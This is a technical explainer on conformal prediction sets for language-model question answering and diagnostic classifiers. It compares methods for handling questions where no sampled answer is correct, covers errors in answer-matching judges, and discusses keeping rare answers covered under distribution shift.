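| TriviaQA (trivia) | 81% | 81% | 68% |
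| OpenNQ (Google searches) | 70% | 73% | 56% |
| PopQA (facts about named subjects) | 53% | 49% | 37% |
| SimpleQA (deliberately hard facts) | 37% | 34% | 21% |

The coverage target was 90%. Actual coverage exactly equaled the share of questions with a match in every cell of the table, and in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and question set overall, because the prediction sets had no candidates left to add.

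These failures are related to how obscure the question's subject is. PopQA records each subject's popularity. In an exploratory test with five models, Azizi used simple features of the question to predict whether the samples would contain the right answer. Adding popularity to those features raised the prediction score from 0.69 to 0.80, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Dropping the questions that fail

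Two earlier methods from 2024, LofreeCP (from *API Is Enough*) and ConU, score an answer mainly by how often the model repeats it, though ConU's score also includes how well the answer agrees with the other samples. Such scores penalize answers that the model rarely gives. If the right answer appears once in 20 samples, its plain frequency score is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, so the threshold may remove it even though the model did produce it.

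A more serious problem arises in calibration when the samples for a question contain no admissible answer, because there is then no correct candidate to score. Azizi points out that ConU's guarantee requires a correct candidate for every calibration question and assumes that one exists for every new question. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual practice of discarding calibration questions that fail this requirement.

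In our example, discarding the questions where the model never generated the right answer leaves 440. With a 90% target, the threshold keeps the right answer in about 90% of cases where the model generated it. But those cases are only 88% of the total, so overall coverage is 0.88 × 0.90, or about 79%. A user who takes the 90% to apply to all questions will see about twice as many errors as expected. The developer may not notice the problem if the failed questions are also dropped from the test set, because measured coverage will then be about 90%.

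The alternative is to keep the failed questions and give them an infinite score, the worst possible. For a 90% target, the threshold is the 451st smallest of 500 scores. Only 440 scores are finite, so the threshold is infinite. Every set therefore contains all the sampled answers, and coverage is about 88%. For an 80% target, the threshold is the 401st smallest score, which is finite, and the sets reach 80% coverage over all questions.

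Dropping questions still gives a valid guarantee for questions where the model generates the right answer, but the user can't tell which questions those are.

Another comparison suggests that LofreeCP has its own limit on coverage. In *COPU*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran it on TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B. Its coverage stayed between 64% and 65% as the target rose from 68% to 75%. The model alone can't explain this, since two other methods reached 76% with the same model and dataset.

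### Stating the lowest achievable error

One honest response is to tell the user which targets are out of reach. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, define a minimum achievable risk level for n calibration questions:

minimum risk level = (calibration questions with no admissible sample) / (n+1)

In our example this is 60/501, or 12.0%. The method then chooses the strictest threshold for which

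(calibration questions that the sets miss + 1) / (n+1) ≤ α

The added 1 accounts for the case where the sets miss the new question too. Since the sets miss the 60 failed questions at any threshold, the lowest α this rule allows is 61/501, or 12.2%, slightly above the stated minimum.

For targets at or above the minimum, Li and colleagues give the usual marginal guarantee without assuming that every question has an admissible sample. But the guarantee is unreliable close to the minimum, because the minimum is an estimate. If the true failure rate is 12%, more than a fifth of calibration sets of 500 questions will contain 54 failures or fewer. The rule would then accept a target of 11%, which no prediction set drawn from those samples could achieve.

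The tests used 4,000 questions from each of six datasets, including medical and financial ones, and five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, with 20 samples per question. Coverage typically fell short of the target when the requested error was below the minimum, and was close to or above the target when the requested error was higher than the minimum. Drawing more samples lowered the minimum, but each increase lowered it by less.

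The score combines the size of an answer's group, the answer's similarity to the other samples, and the model's token-level uncertainty. Removing parts of the score changed the size of the prediction sets much more than their coverage.

### Bounding sampling and selection failures separately

MiRD, the method that Hu and colleagues propose, separates two ways of missing the right answer. Let f be the probability that no sampled answer is admissible, and s the probability that the threshold removes every admissible answer when there was at least one. Then

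overall error = f + s·(1−f)

With f = 12% and s = 10%, the overall error is 20.8%. For an overall error of at most 15%, the threshold could remove the right answer in no more than 3.4% of the cases where the model generated it.

MiRD bounds f by (failures + 1)/(n+1). The bound holds on average over calibration sets, so it can be tighter than the high-confidence bounds in some earlier work. To control s, the method keeps all the calibration questions and scores each by one minus the frequency of the reference answer among the samples, so a failed question gets the worst possible score, 1. It then uses the usual conformal threshold.

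The formal guarantee for s also assumes that, among new questions where sampling succeeds, the right answer's score is exchangeable with all the calibration scores, including those of the failed questions. This assumption is false whenever some calibration questions fail, because only failed questions score 1. With this score, the violation is harmless because including the failed questions can only raise the threshold. The sets therefore contain everything they would have contained if the developer had dropped those questions. Hu and colleagues give this argument in an appendix.

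The combined bound is looser than it needs to be because it counts the failed questions twice, in f and in the threshold. In our example, with a 90% target for the selection step, the threshold is 1, so every set contains all the sampled answers. The overall error is then about 12%, while the bound allows 20.8%. With an 80% target, overall coverage would be about 80%, but the formula guarantees only 70%.

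Hu and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and averaged the results over 500 random splits of the data. On TriviaQA, the measured sampling-failure rates were within 0.1 percentage points of the bound in every setting they tabulate, and overall error stayed below its looser bound for all eight models. MiRD was also more consistent than ConU in giving hard questions larger sets than easy ones.

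### Promising coverage only where the answer was sampled

Azizi states the narrower guarantee explicitly. The model rewrites each question five ways, then answers each version ten times. The method groups the 50 answers by meaning and ranks the groups by size. An answer's score is the share of samples in the groups ranked above its own, divided by a weight that grows with the disagreement among the samples. Questions that produce more disagreement therefore get a more lenient threshold.

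If the developer calibrates only on questions with a matching sample, the sets have at least 90% coverage among future questions that also have one. Coverage is zero on all other questions.

The weighting made almost no difference. Sets averaged about 2.2 answers with or without its tuned component. In a wider test with five models, nearly 98% of the sets contained every sampled answer before any tuning.

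To make the narrower promise usable, Azizi trains a classifier to predict, from the question alone, whether the samples will contain the right answer. The method then calibrates and reports coverage only for questions the classifier accepts. If a share ρ of the accepted questions turn out to have no match, coverage among them satisfies

1−α−ρ ≤ coverage ≤ 1−ρ

The classifier's errors therefore matter as much as the conformal threshold. The next table shows results for five models under increasingly strict rules for accepting a question.

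| Minimum predicted probability of a match | Questions accepted | Accepted questions with no match (ρ) | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 33% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 27% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 19% | 16% | 84% |

Even when the classifier rejected four out of five questions, the sets couldn't reach 90% coverage for the rest. In the main experiment, coverage averaged 74% among accepted questions and 65% among all questions. Those averages exclude runs in which the classifier did little better than chance, so they somewhat favour the method.

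### Inserting the reference answer

In calibration, COPU draws several answers from the model, usually five, removes duplicates and adds the reference answer if the model didn't generate it. It then feeds the question and each candidate back to the model and multiplies the probabilities the model gives the candidate's tokens. A softmax over these products gives each candidate a share, and the candidate's score is one minus that share.

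This method is appealing because a model can score any text with it, including an answer that it would almost never generate. However, the softmax brings the scores closer together because its inputs are all between 0 and 1. If one of five candidates has a probability near 1 and the others are near 0, the first scores about 0.60 and the others about 0.85. The scores also depend on the number of different candidates.

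Nobody knows the reference answer to a new question, so this step can't add it to the user's prediction set. In our example, the developer could set a threshold that the right answer would pass at least 90% of the time. But for 12% of questions the right answer isn't among the candidates, so the guaranteed coverage is only 78%.

The published results look much better than this. With a 90% target, six models of 6 to 8 billion parameters had coverage between 87% and 97% on four datasets. In another test, coverage stayed near 90% however many answers Wang and colleagues sampled, which is odd for a method that depends on sampling. They seem, from their description, to have inserted the reference answer for the test questions too. If so, the figures measure how often the right answer would pass the threshold if it were always available, rather than how often a user would find it in the set.

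Scoring by re-prompting could be more useful if candidates also came from another source, such as a search engine, but the COPU experiments don't include this.

### Deciding when to stop and when to admit ignorance

The remaining option is to add a label meaning "some answer that the model didn't generate", much like the extra option for unseen diagnoses in the previous section. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* does this with a method called Conformal Prediction with Query Oracle (CPQ). CPQ uses the missing mass to determine when to add this label and how many answers to draw. Here, the missing mass is the total probability of the answers that the model hasn't yet given to the question.

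Consider first when to stop. After t draws, one more draw lowers the expected missing mass by

Σ p(y)² · (1−p(y))^t

An answer y contributes to the sum only if it was absent from the first t draws and appears on the next one, which removes p(y) from the unseen total. CPQ estimates this sum by 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that have appeared exactly twice. Suppose 20 draws give one answer 16 times, another twice and two others once each. The estimated missing mass is 2/20, or 10%, and one more draw should lower it by about 2/400, or half a percentage point.

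CPQ keeps sampling while the expected reduction is above a cutoff. The developer sets this cutoff using separate calibration questions, so that the average number of draws stays within a chosen budget. Questions where more draws are likely to help therefore get more draws. The estimated reduction is zero until some answer has appeared twice, so the rule needs a minimum number of draws to avoid stopping immediately.

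CPQ then scores each sampled answer as one minus its estimated probability, and the extra label as two minus the missing mass. The extra label's score is never below 1, so it enters a set only when the sampled answers alone can't meet the target, starting where the missing mass is largest.

In our example with 60 failures, the threshold for a 90% target is the 451st score, or the 11th smallest among the failed questions. The label then appears for every new question whose missing mass is at least that of the 11th failed question. The set is guaranteed to contain either the right answer or the label at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

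The researchers tested CPQ on two reasoning tasks with Llama-3-8B and on arithmetic problems with Mixtral-8x7B, using 250 to 300 questions per task. They compared it with *Conformal Language Modeling* and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, after adding the same label to both. All three methods used the same average number of draws. The table shows how often the label appeared in a set.

| Task | Target | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
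|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

CPQ used the label least often on every task, though the results varied considerably between random splits. The reported coverage counts any set with the label as correct. On the arithmetic problems, CPQ had 95% coverage and used the label in 16% of sets, so at least 79% of sets contained the right answer itself. On the date questions, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 46%.

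Azizi got worse results in a harder test, which applied CPQ's calibration step, without its adaptive stopping rule, to 29 combinations of model and question set, with 50 answers per question. The target was again 90%. Azizi compared this method with a detector trained on 15 features, including the disagreement among the samples and the share of refusals.

| Rule for adding the label | Sets with the label | Labels that were justified | Coverage, counting the label |
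|---|---|---|---|
| CPQ's calibration step | 85% | 38% | 99% |
| Trained detector | 46% | 57% | 92% |

In 24 of the 29 combinations, CPQ's calibration step added the label to every set. The detector was more selective, but its training data could include the same questions answered by other models, so it may do worse on new questions.

Missing mass can mislead. In two of the recorded examples, the estimate is higher for the question the model got right than for the one it got wrong. Asked which European city has the Museum of Bags and Purses, Qwen3-8B answered Antwerp in 36 of 50 samples and Madrid in the other 14, but never the right answer, Amsterdam. No answer appeared only once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. Asked who directed three films, the same model gave the right answer, Kevin Macdonald, 48 times and two wrong names once each, so the estimate is 4%.

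Missing mass measures how much the model's further answers would differ from those already drawn, so a model that keeps repeating the same mistakes has little of it. Across the 29 combinations, the missing-mass estimate distinguished failed questions from successful ones barely better than chance, at 0.55.

### Comparing the costs

The next table applies each approach to the example in which 60 of 500 calibration questions fail, with the error level set at 10%.

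| Approach | What the developer can promise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrate only on successful questions (ConU, Azizi) | 90% coverage where the model generates the right answer, which is about 79% overall | The user can't tell which questions the promise covers |
| Minimum risk level (Li and colleagues) | Nothing at 90%, but 87.8% is available | The user must accept a higher error |
| MiRD (Hu and colleagues) | 79% overall, though actual coverage would be about 88% | Every set contains all the sampled answers |
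| COPU (Wang and colleagues) | 78% overall | The method needs token probabilities and another model call for each candidate |
| CPQ | 90%, counting the extra label | Some sets don't name the right answer |

Only drawing better candidates raises the limit, and this can take a lot of compute. On TriviaQA, Hu and colleagues reduced sampling failures for Llama-3.1-8B from 17.8% to 10.7% by drawing 20 answers instead of five. The 70-billion-parameter version failed on only 6.9% of questions with five answers, but if compute is proportional to model size, those five answers take about twice as much compute as 20 from the smaller model.

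On harder questions, neither sampling more answers nor using a larger model was enough. When Azizi increased the number of answers from five to 50, the share of questions with a match rose by 3 to 14 points wherever there was much room for improvement. Most of that gain came early, and the last 10 answers added only about 0.6 points. Replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B raised the share across all six question sets from 61% to 66%, but the larger model reached only 37% on SimpleQA. None of these studies tested a frontier model, which would probably fail less often.

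### When the judge is wrong

All of these figures depend on a program that decides whether a sampled answer means the same as the reference answer. Hu and colleagues tried several rules for this on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B. One accepts an answer if its similarity to the reference exceeds a cutoff. Another, called entailment, uses a second model to check whether one answer implies the other without contradiction. The table shows the share of questions with no admissible sample.

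| Rule for accepting an answer | 5 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Similarity above 0.6 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Entailment | 17.8% | 10.7% |

At 20 samples, the failure rate ranges from 0.4% to 10.7% depending on the rule. A developer could make a 95% target look achievable just by choosing a lenient one. Azizi found a similar effect by replacing the model that measures similarity while keeping the generated answers the same. On PopQA, the share of questions with a match rose from 54% to 76% with one replacement and to 100% with another, which treated nearly everything as equivalent.

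A language model can serve as the judge instead, but it also makes mistakes. Azizi had two versions of Gemini recheck 4,118 cases where the automatic rule had found no match. The first labeled 168 of them as matches, and the second agreed on only 73 of those. Neither rechecked the answers that the rule had accepted.

Wrong acceptances are the more dangerous error because they make coverage look higher than it is. If the judge wrongly counts a share e of all questions as covered, true coverage can be as low as 1−α−e. Rare answers may be especially prone to this error. For example, "hepatitis D" and "hepatitis B" differ by one letter, so a lenient rule could accept the common disease when the patient has the rare one. A developer can estimate e by having a person check a random sample of accepted answers, with extra checks where the reference answer is rare.

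## Keeping rare answers covered when the data change

Every guarantee so far assumes that calibration and test cases are exchangeable, which may stop being true once a system is in use. An epidemic can make a rare disease common while the symptoms of each disease stay much the same. A new clinic may see the same diseases but describe them differently. If every answer has its own threshold, the coverage guarantees still hold during the epidemic but not at the new clinic.

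### When answers become more or less common

Take the earlier predictor with a single threshold, which covers 94% of common cases and 14% of rare ones. When the rare answer is right in 5% of cases, overall coverage is 90%. Suppose its share rises to 20%, while the questions belonging to each answer stay alike. Overall coverage is then

0.80 × 94% + 0.20 × 14% = 78%

Coverage of the rare answer hasn't changed, but that answer now counts for more in the average. If its share fell to 1% instead, overall coverage would rise to 93%, and the predictor would seem to have improved.

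Recalibrating on the new mix of cases brings average coverage back to 90%. If we know the new frequencies, we can do this without new labels by counting each rare calibration case as 20/5 = 4 cases and each common one as 80/95 = 0.84. But by the earlier formula, the rare answer's coverage could still be as low as 50%.

Classwise thresholds don't depend on how common each answer is, so both answers keep 90% coverage and the average stays at 90% when the mix changes. But when several answers share a threshold, their average coverage can fall if the poorly covered ones become more common.

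How often a given prediction set is right can still change with the rare answer's share, even when both thresholds stay the same. In the example from Sadinle and colleagues, a set containing only the rare answer was right about 29% of the time when that answer's share was 5%. At a share of 20%, the same set is right about 66% of the time.

*The Label Complexity of Class Conditional Coverage under Distribution Shift* (Han and Qu, 2026) checks the classwise guarantee in simulations with 10 and 60 answers. After the frequencies changed, the worst-covered answer still had about 89% coverage against a 90% target. But this was an easy test, because a single threshold did almost as well.

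### When the questions change

In the same two-answer example, the rare answer's classwise threshold covers 90% of rare cases, whose measurements average +1. If rare cases at a new clinic average 0, the same threshold covers only 61% of them. More calibration cases from the old clinic wouldn't help. Overall coverage would fall only from 90% to about 89%, because the common cases haven't changed.

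Han and Qu found a similar pattern in recordings of people's joints as they performed 60 actions. They calibrated a single threshold on some people and tested it on others. Overall coverage stayed near 90%, but it was about 70% for the worst action and below 80% for ten actions.

They then tried classwise thresholds, still using only the old data. The table shows how many percentage points of coverage this added over a single threshold, averaged across ten random splits.

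| Calibration data → new data | Worst class | Average of the worst-covered tenth of classes |
|---|---|---|
| Joint recordings → different people | +6.2 | +5.7 |
| Joint recordings → different camera angle | +6.0 | +5.3 |
| Joint recordings → different sensor and people | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Clean photographs → noisy ones | +22.9 | +12.4 |
| Clip art → photographs | +57.4 | +4.9 |
| Sketches → photographs | +10.1 | −9.8 |

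Classwise thresholds set on the old data often helped, but not always. When the sensor changed, a single threshold reached only about half its overall coverage target and had zero coverage for one of the five actions. Classwise thresholds made almost no difference. When the data changed from sketches to photographs, classwise thresholds lowered average coverage for the worst-covered tenth of classes.

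Prediction sets for language models can fail just as badly when the questions change, although the evidence concerns average coverage. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated sets for LLaMA-3.1-8B on psychology questions to miss the right answer at most 28% of the time. On mathematics questions, the sets missed it 83% of the time.

### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

A developer at a new clinic may have thousands of notes but no confirmed diagnoses. Han and Qu prove that, without further assumptions, no method can use such data to guarantee coverage of every answer while keeping the prediction sets as small as possible.

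Suppose 2% of the new notes describe an unfamiliar combination of symptoms, and another 0.5% look ordinary but belong to patients with a certain rare disease. The patients with unfamiliar symptoms might all have this disease, or none of them might. The notes are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the notes must return the same prediction sets.

If these patients all have the disease, they make up 80% of its cases. To reach 90% coverage, the method must include the disease in the sets for at least 87.5% of them, even if it covers every ordinary-looking case. If none of them have it, including it only makes their sets larger. If any of 100 equally rare diseases could be the explanation, the sets for these patients must contain at least 87.5 diseases on average.

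We could avoid this problem by making one of two assumptions. If only the answer frequencies have changed, the old classwise thresholds still work. If a given note still implies the same probability of each disease, we can reweight the old cases to resemble the new ones. We can't confirm either assumption from unlabelled notes.

Using the model's own guesses as labels doesn't help much, and the guesses are least accurate for the classes that most need better coverage. Han and Qu calculated the maximum gain from one family of such methods, assuming unlimited unlabelled data and ideal settings. For the classes whose coverage had fallen below 80%, 100 real labels plus the guesses were at most as useful as 108 real labels.

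*Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a lower bound on average coverage for thresholds based on a classifier's guesses at the answers, assuming that answer frequencies stay fixed. The bound gets weaker as the classifier makes more errors and as the new questions for each answer differ more from the old ones.

### How many new labels are needed

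If the developer has labelled cases from the new setting, they can run classwise calibration again. The number of cases they need depends on how strong a guarantee they want.

| Goal, with a 90% target | New labelled cases per answer |
|---|---|
| A finite threshold, with at least 90% coverage averaged over calibration sets | 9 |
| Coverage close to that from plentiful new labels, in the joint-recording tests | about 25 |
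| 95% confidence that all of 60 answers have at least 90% coverage | 74 |
| The same for 1,000 answers | 101 |

The last two rows follow from a short calculation. If the threshold is the highest of m scores, it is too strict only when all m scores fall among the best 90% of that answer's scores, which happens with probability 0.9^m. For 60 answers, Han and Qu allow each one a failure probability of 0.05/120, or about 0.04%, and 74 is the first m that meets this. (The 120 is twice the number of answers because they reserve half the allowance for limiting how lenient the thresholds can be.)

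Requiring confidence in every threshold makes the sets larger. With 79 labels per action, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary classwise calibration, and with 149 they were 2.3 times as large. Setting thresholds more precisely takes more labels, about four times as many to halve the permitted error. Han and Qu prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

Labelling new cases at random is inefficient for rare answers. In a simulation with 345 classes, where the most common was ten times as frequent as the rarest, each class needed 91 labels. After 345 × 91 = 31,395 random draws, which would have been enough if spread evenly, 59% of the classes still had fewer than 91. Searching for rare cases deliberately is better, as long as the search doesn't depend on the model. If staff collect only cases where the model suggested a rare disease, the model's scores for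 that disease will look too good and the disease's threshold will be too strict.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) uses recent labels to train a second model that identifies questions the old model is likely to get wrong. The method still guarantees average coverage, but not coverage for each individual answer.

### CALCoDe: finding the badly covered answers first

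CALCoDe, a method published in July 2026, gives extra protection only to answers that appear to need it. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, designed it for models that diagnose an image by comparing it with written descriptions of each disease. It works as follows:

1. Divide a validation set into five parts. Test each part with thresholds computed from the other four, and record the coverage of each disease.
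2. With a 95% target, flag every disease whose coverage is below 90% or that has fewer than ten validation cases.
3. Using a separate calibration set, compute a classwise threshold for each flagged disease.
4. For a new image, compute a local threshold that gives more weight to similar calibration images. For flagged diseases, use whichever is higher, the local or the classwise threshold.

The classwise guarantee still holds for flagged diseases because the calibration cases are not used to choose them. Taking the higher threshold ensures that the extra protection never removes a disease from a set. If an image looks too unfamiliar, a separate check refers it to a person, and the guarantee covers only the images that the check accepts. The guarantee also applies only if new cases of a disease resemble the calibration cases, as with other classwise guarantees.

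Akhtar and Tanveer calibrated on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, and tested on two other collections without using their labels. The table gives averages over four models. Each cell shows overall coverage, coverage of the worst-covered disease and average set size.

| Method | ISIC 2019 (7 diseases) | PAD-UFES-20 (5 diseases) |
|---|---|---|
| Classwise | 93.8%; 80.9%; 6.08 | 94.7%; 75.1%; 4.14 |
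| Soft version of TACP | 97.0%; 92.6%; 6.74 | 94.6%; 82.1%; 4.53 |
| Local thresholds only | 97.3%; 86.4%; 6.45 | 99.8%; 98.9%; 4.99 |
| CALCoDe | 98.9%; 97.0%; 6.71 | 99.9%; 98.9%; 4.99 |

CALCoDe was the only method to reach 95% coverage, both overall and for the worst disease, with every model on both collections. It referred 13% of the ISIC images and 32% of the PAD-UFES-20 images to a person, and the table leaves these out. Its coverage was about the same without the referrals, so they don't explain it.

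The coverage figures are much less impressive given the size of the sets. On ISIC, 79% of the sets contained all seven diseases, and on PAD-UFES-20, 99% contained all five. Random sets of the same average size would cover each disease about 96% of the time on ISIC and almost always on PAD-UFES-20.

The sets were large even without the extra thresholds, because the models couldn't distinguish the diseases well in the new images. Averaged over all the tests, the thresholds raised the lowest coverage for any disease from 91.7% to 97.9% and added only 0.17 diseases to each set.

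The results support looking directly for badly covered answers instead of assuming that they are the rarest. With one model on ISIC, local thresholds covered only 74% of actinic keratoses (rough patches caused by sun damage) but about 99% of two rarer kinds of lesion. In TACP, an answer's frequency in the old data determines whether it gets help, so the method can miss a failure like this.

### Domain-shift-aware conformal prediction

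*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to old calibration questions that resemble the new ones. The method needs a batch of new questions but not their answers. It converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then trains a classifier to tell old questions from new ones. If the two batches are the same size and the classifier gives an old question a 75% chance of being new, that question's weight is 0.75/0.25 = 3. If the chance is 25%, the weight is one-third.

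The method computes one threshold from the weighted scores, after adding an extra score of infinity that is given the largest weight in the calibration set. If a few questions carry most of the weight, this extra score makes the threshold more lenient. By a formula in the paper, the threshold for a 90% target is always infinite when the weighted cases are equivalent to fewer than nine equally weighted ones, and always finite when they are equivalent to 81 or more.

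Lin and colleagues prove that average coverage is at least 1−α minus a gap. The gap is small if the old questions with the most weight have scores distributed like those of the new questions. The developer can't measure the gap without new labels.

Researchers tested 16 models on MMLU exam questions with six options each. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. With the standard procedure, median coverage was below the 90% target for several models. Reweighting raised the median for every model and helped most where coverage had been worst, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger.

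This weighting protects only average coverage. The same threshold applies to every candidate, the weights depend only on the questions, and the study doesn't report coverage by answer. In the earlier example, no symptom distinguishes the two diseases, and the sets contain only the common one. If the rare disease's share rises from 5% to 20%, the patients' notes look the same, so the weights don't change. Overall coverage falls from 95% to 80%, and the rare disease's coverage stays at zero.

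Reweighting can even lower coverage for the worst-covered answer. Han and Qu tested a similar method in simulations where only the answer frequencies changed. Coverage of the worst-covered answer was 80% to 87% with that method and 88% to 89% with a single unweighted threshold.

### What to monitor and when to recalibrate

Some warning signs don't require labels. A developer can track set sizes, the share of empty sets, and how often each answer appears in the sets. Wang and colleagues' test adds a check on each question. It calculates

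(1 + number of calibration questions on which the model was at least as uncertain) / (number of calibration questions + 1)

If nothing has changed, no more than about 5% of new questions should have a value of 0.05 or less. If 100 of the last 1,000 do, the questions have probably changed. Wang and colleagues declined to answer the flagged questions, which lowered the error on mathematics from 83% to 15%. But models are often less certain when the right answer is rare, so declining to answer could exclude many of the cases we want to protect. Sending flagged questions to a person would be safer.

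These signs can't show whether a rare answer is still covered. To check that, the developer needs to regularly sample new cases, confirm their answers, and measure coverage by answer or frequency band, as in the original audit. How the answers are confirmed must not depend on the prediction set. If doctors test for a disease only when the set lists it, they will never record the cases that the sets miss, and coverage for that disease will look perfect.

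What to do next depends on what has changed:

- **Answer frequencies:** Classwise thresholds can stay as they are. A single threshold needs recalibrating when the average falls too low. In the first example, each additional percentage point of rare cases lowers overall coverage by 0.8 points, so it drops below 88% once the rare share passes 7.5%.
- **Questions:** Both kinds of threshold need new labelled cases.
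- **The model or prompt:** The old questions and answers are still usable if users' questions haven't changed. The developer can run them through the new version and recompute the thresholds. Providers may update hosted models without notice, so it is worth rerunning a fixed sample regularly.

If a developer tests 50 answers each week at the 5% level, two or three will raise false alarms. The developer should therefore confirm an alarm on fresh cases, then set the new threshold on another fresh set. Akhtar and Tanveer leave this kind of repeated recalibration to future work.

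After the questions change, a rare answer may have fewer than nine new cases. The developer must either keep the answer's old threshold, which no longer guarantees coverage, or include the answer in every set. For a dangerous disease, including it is safer until the developer has confirmed enough new cases.
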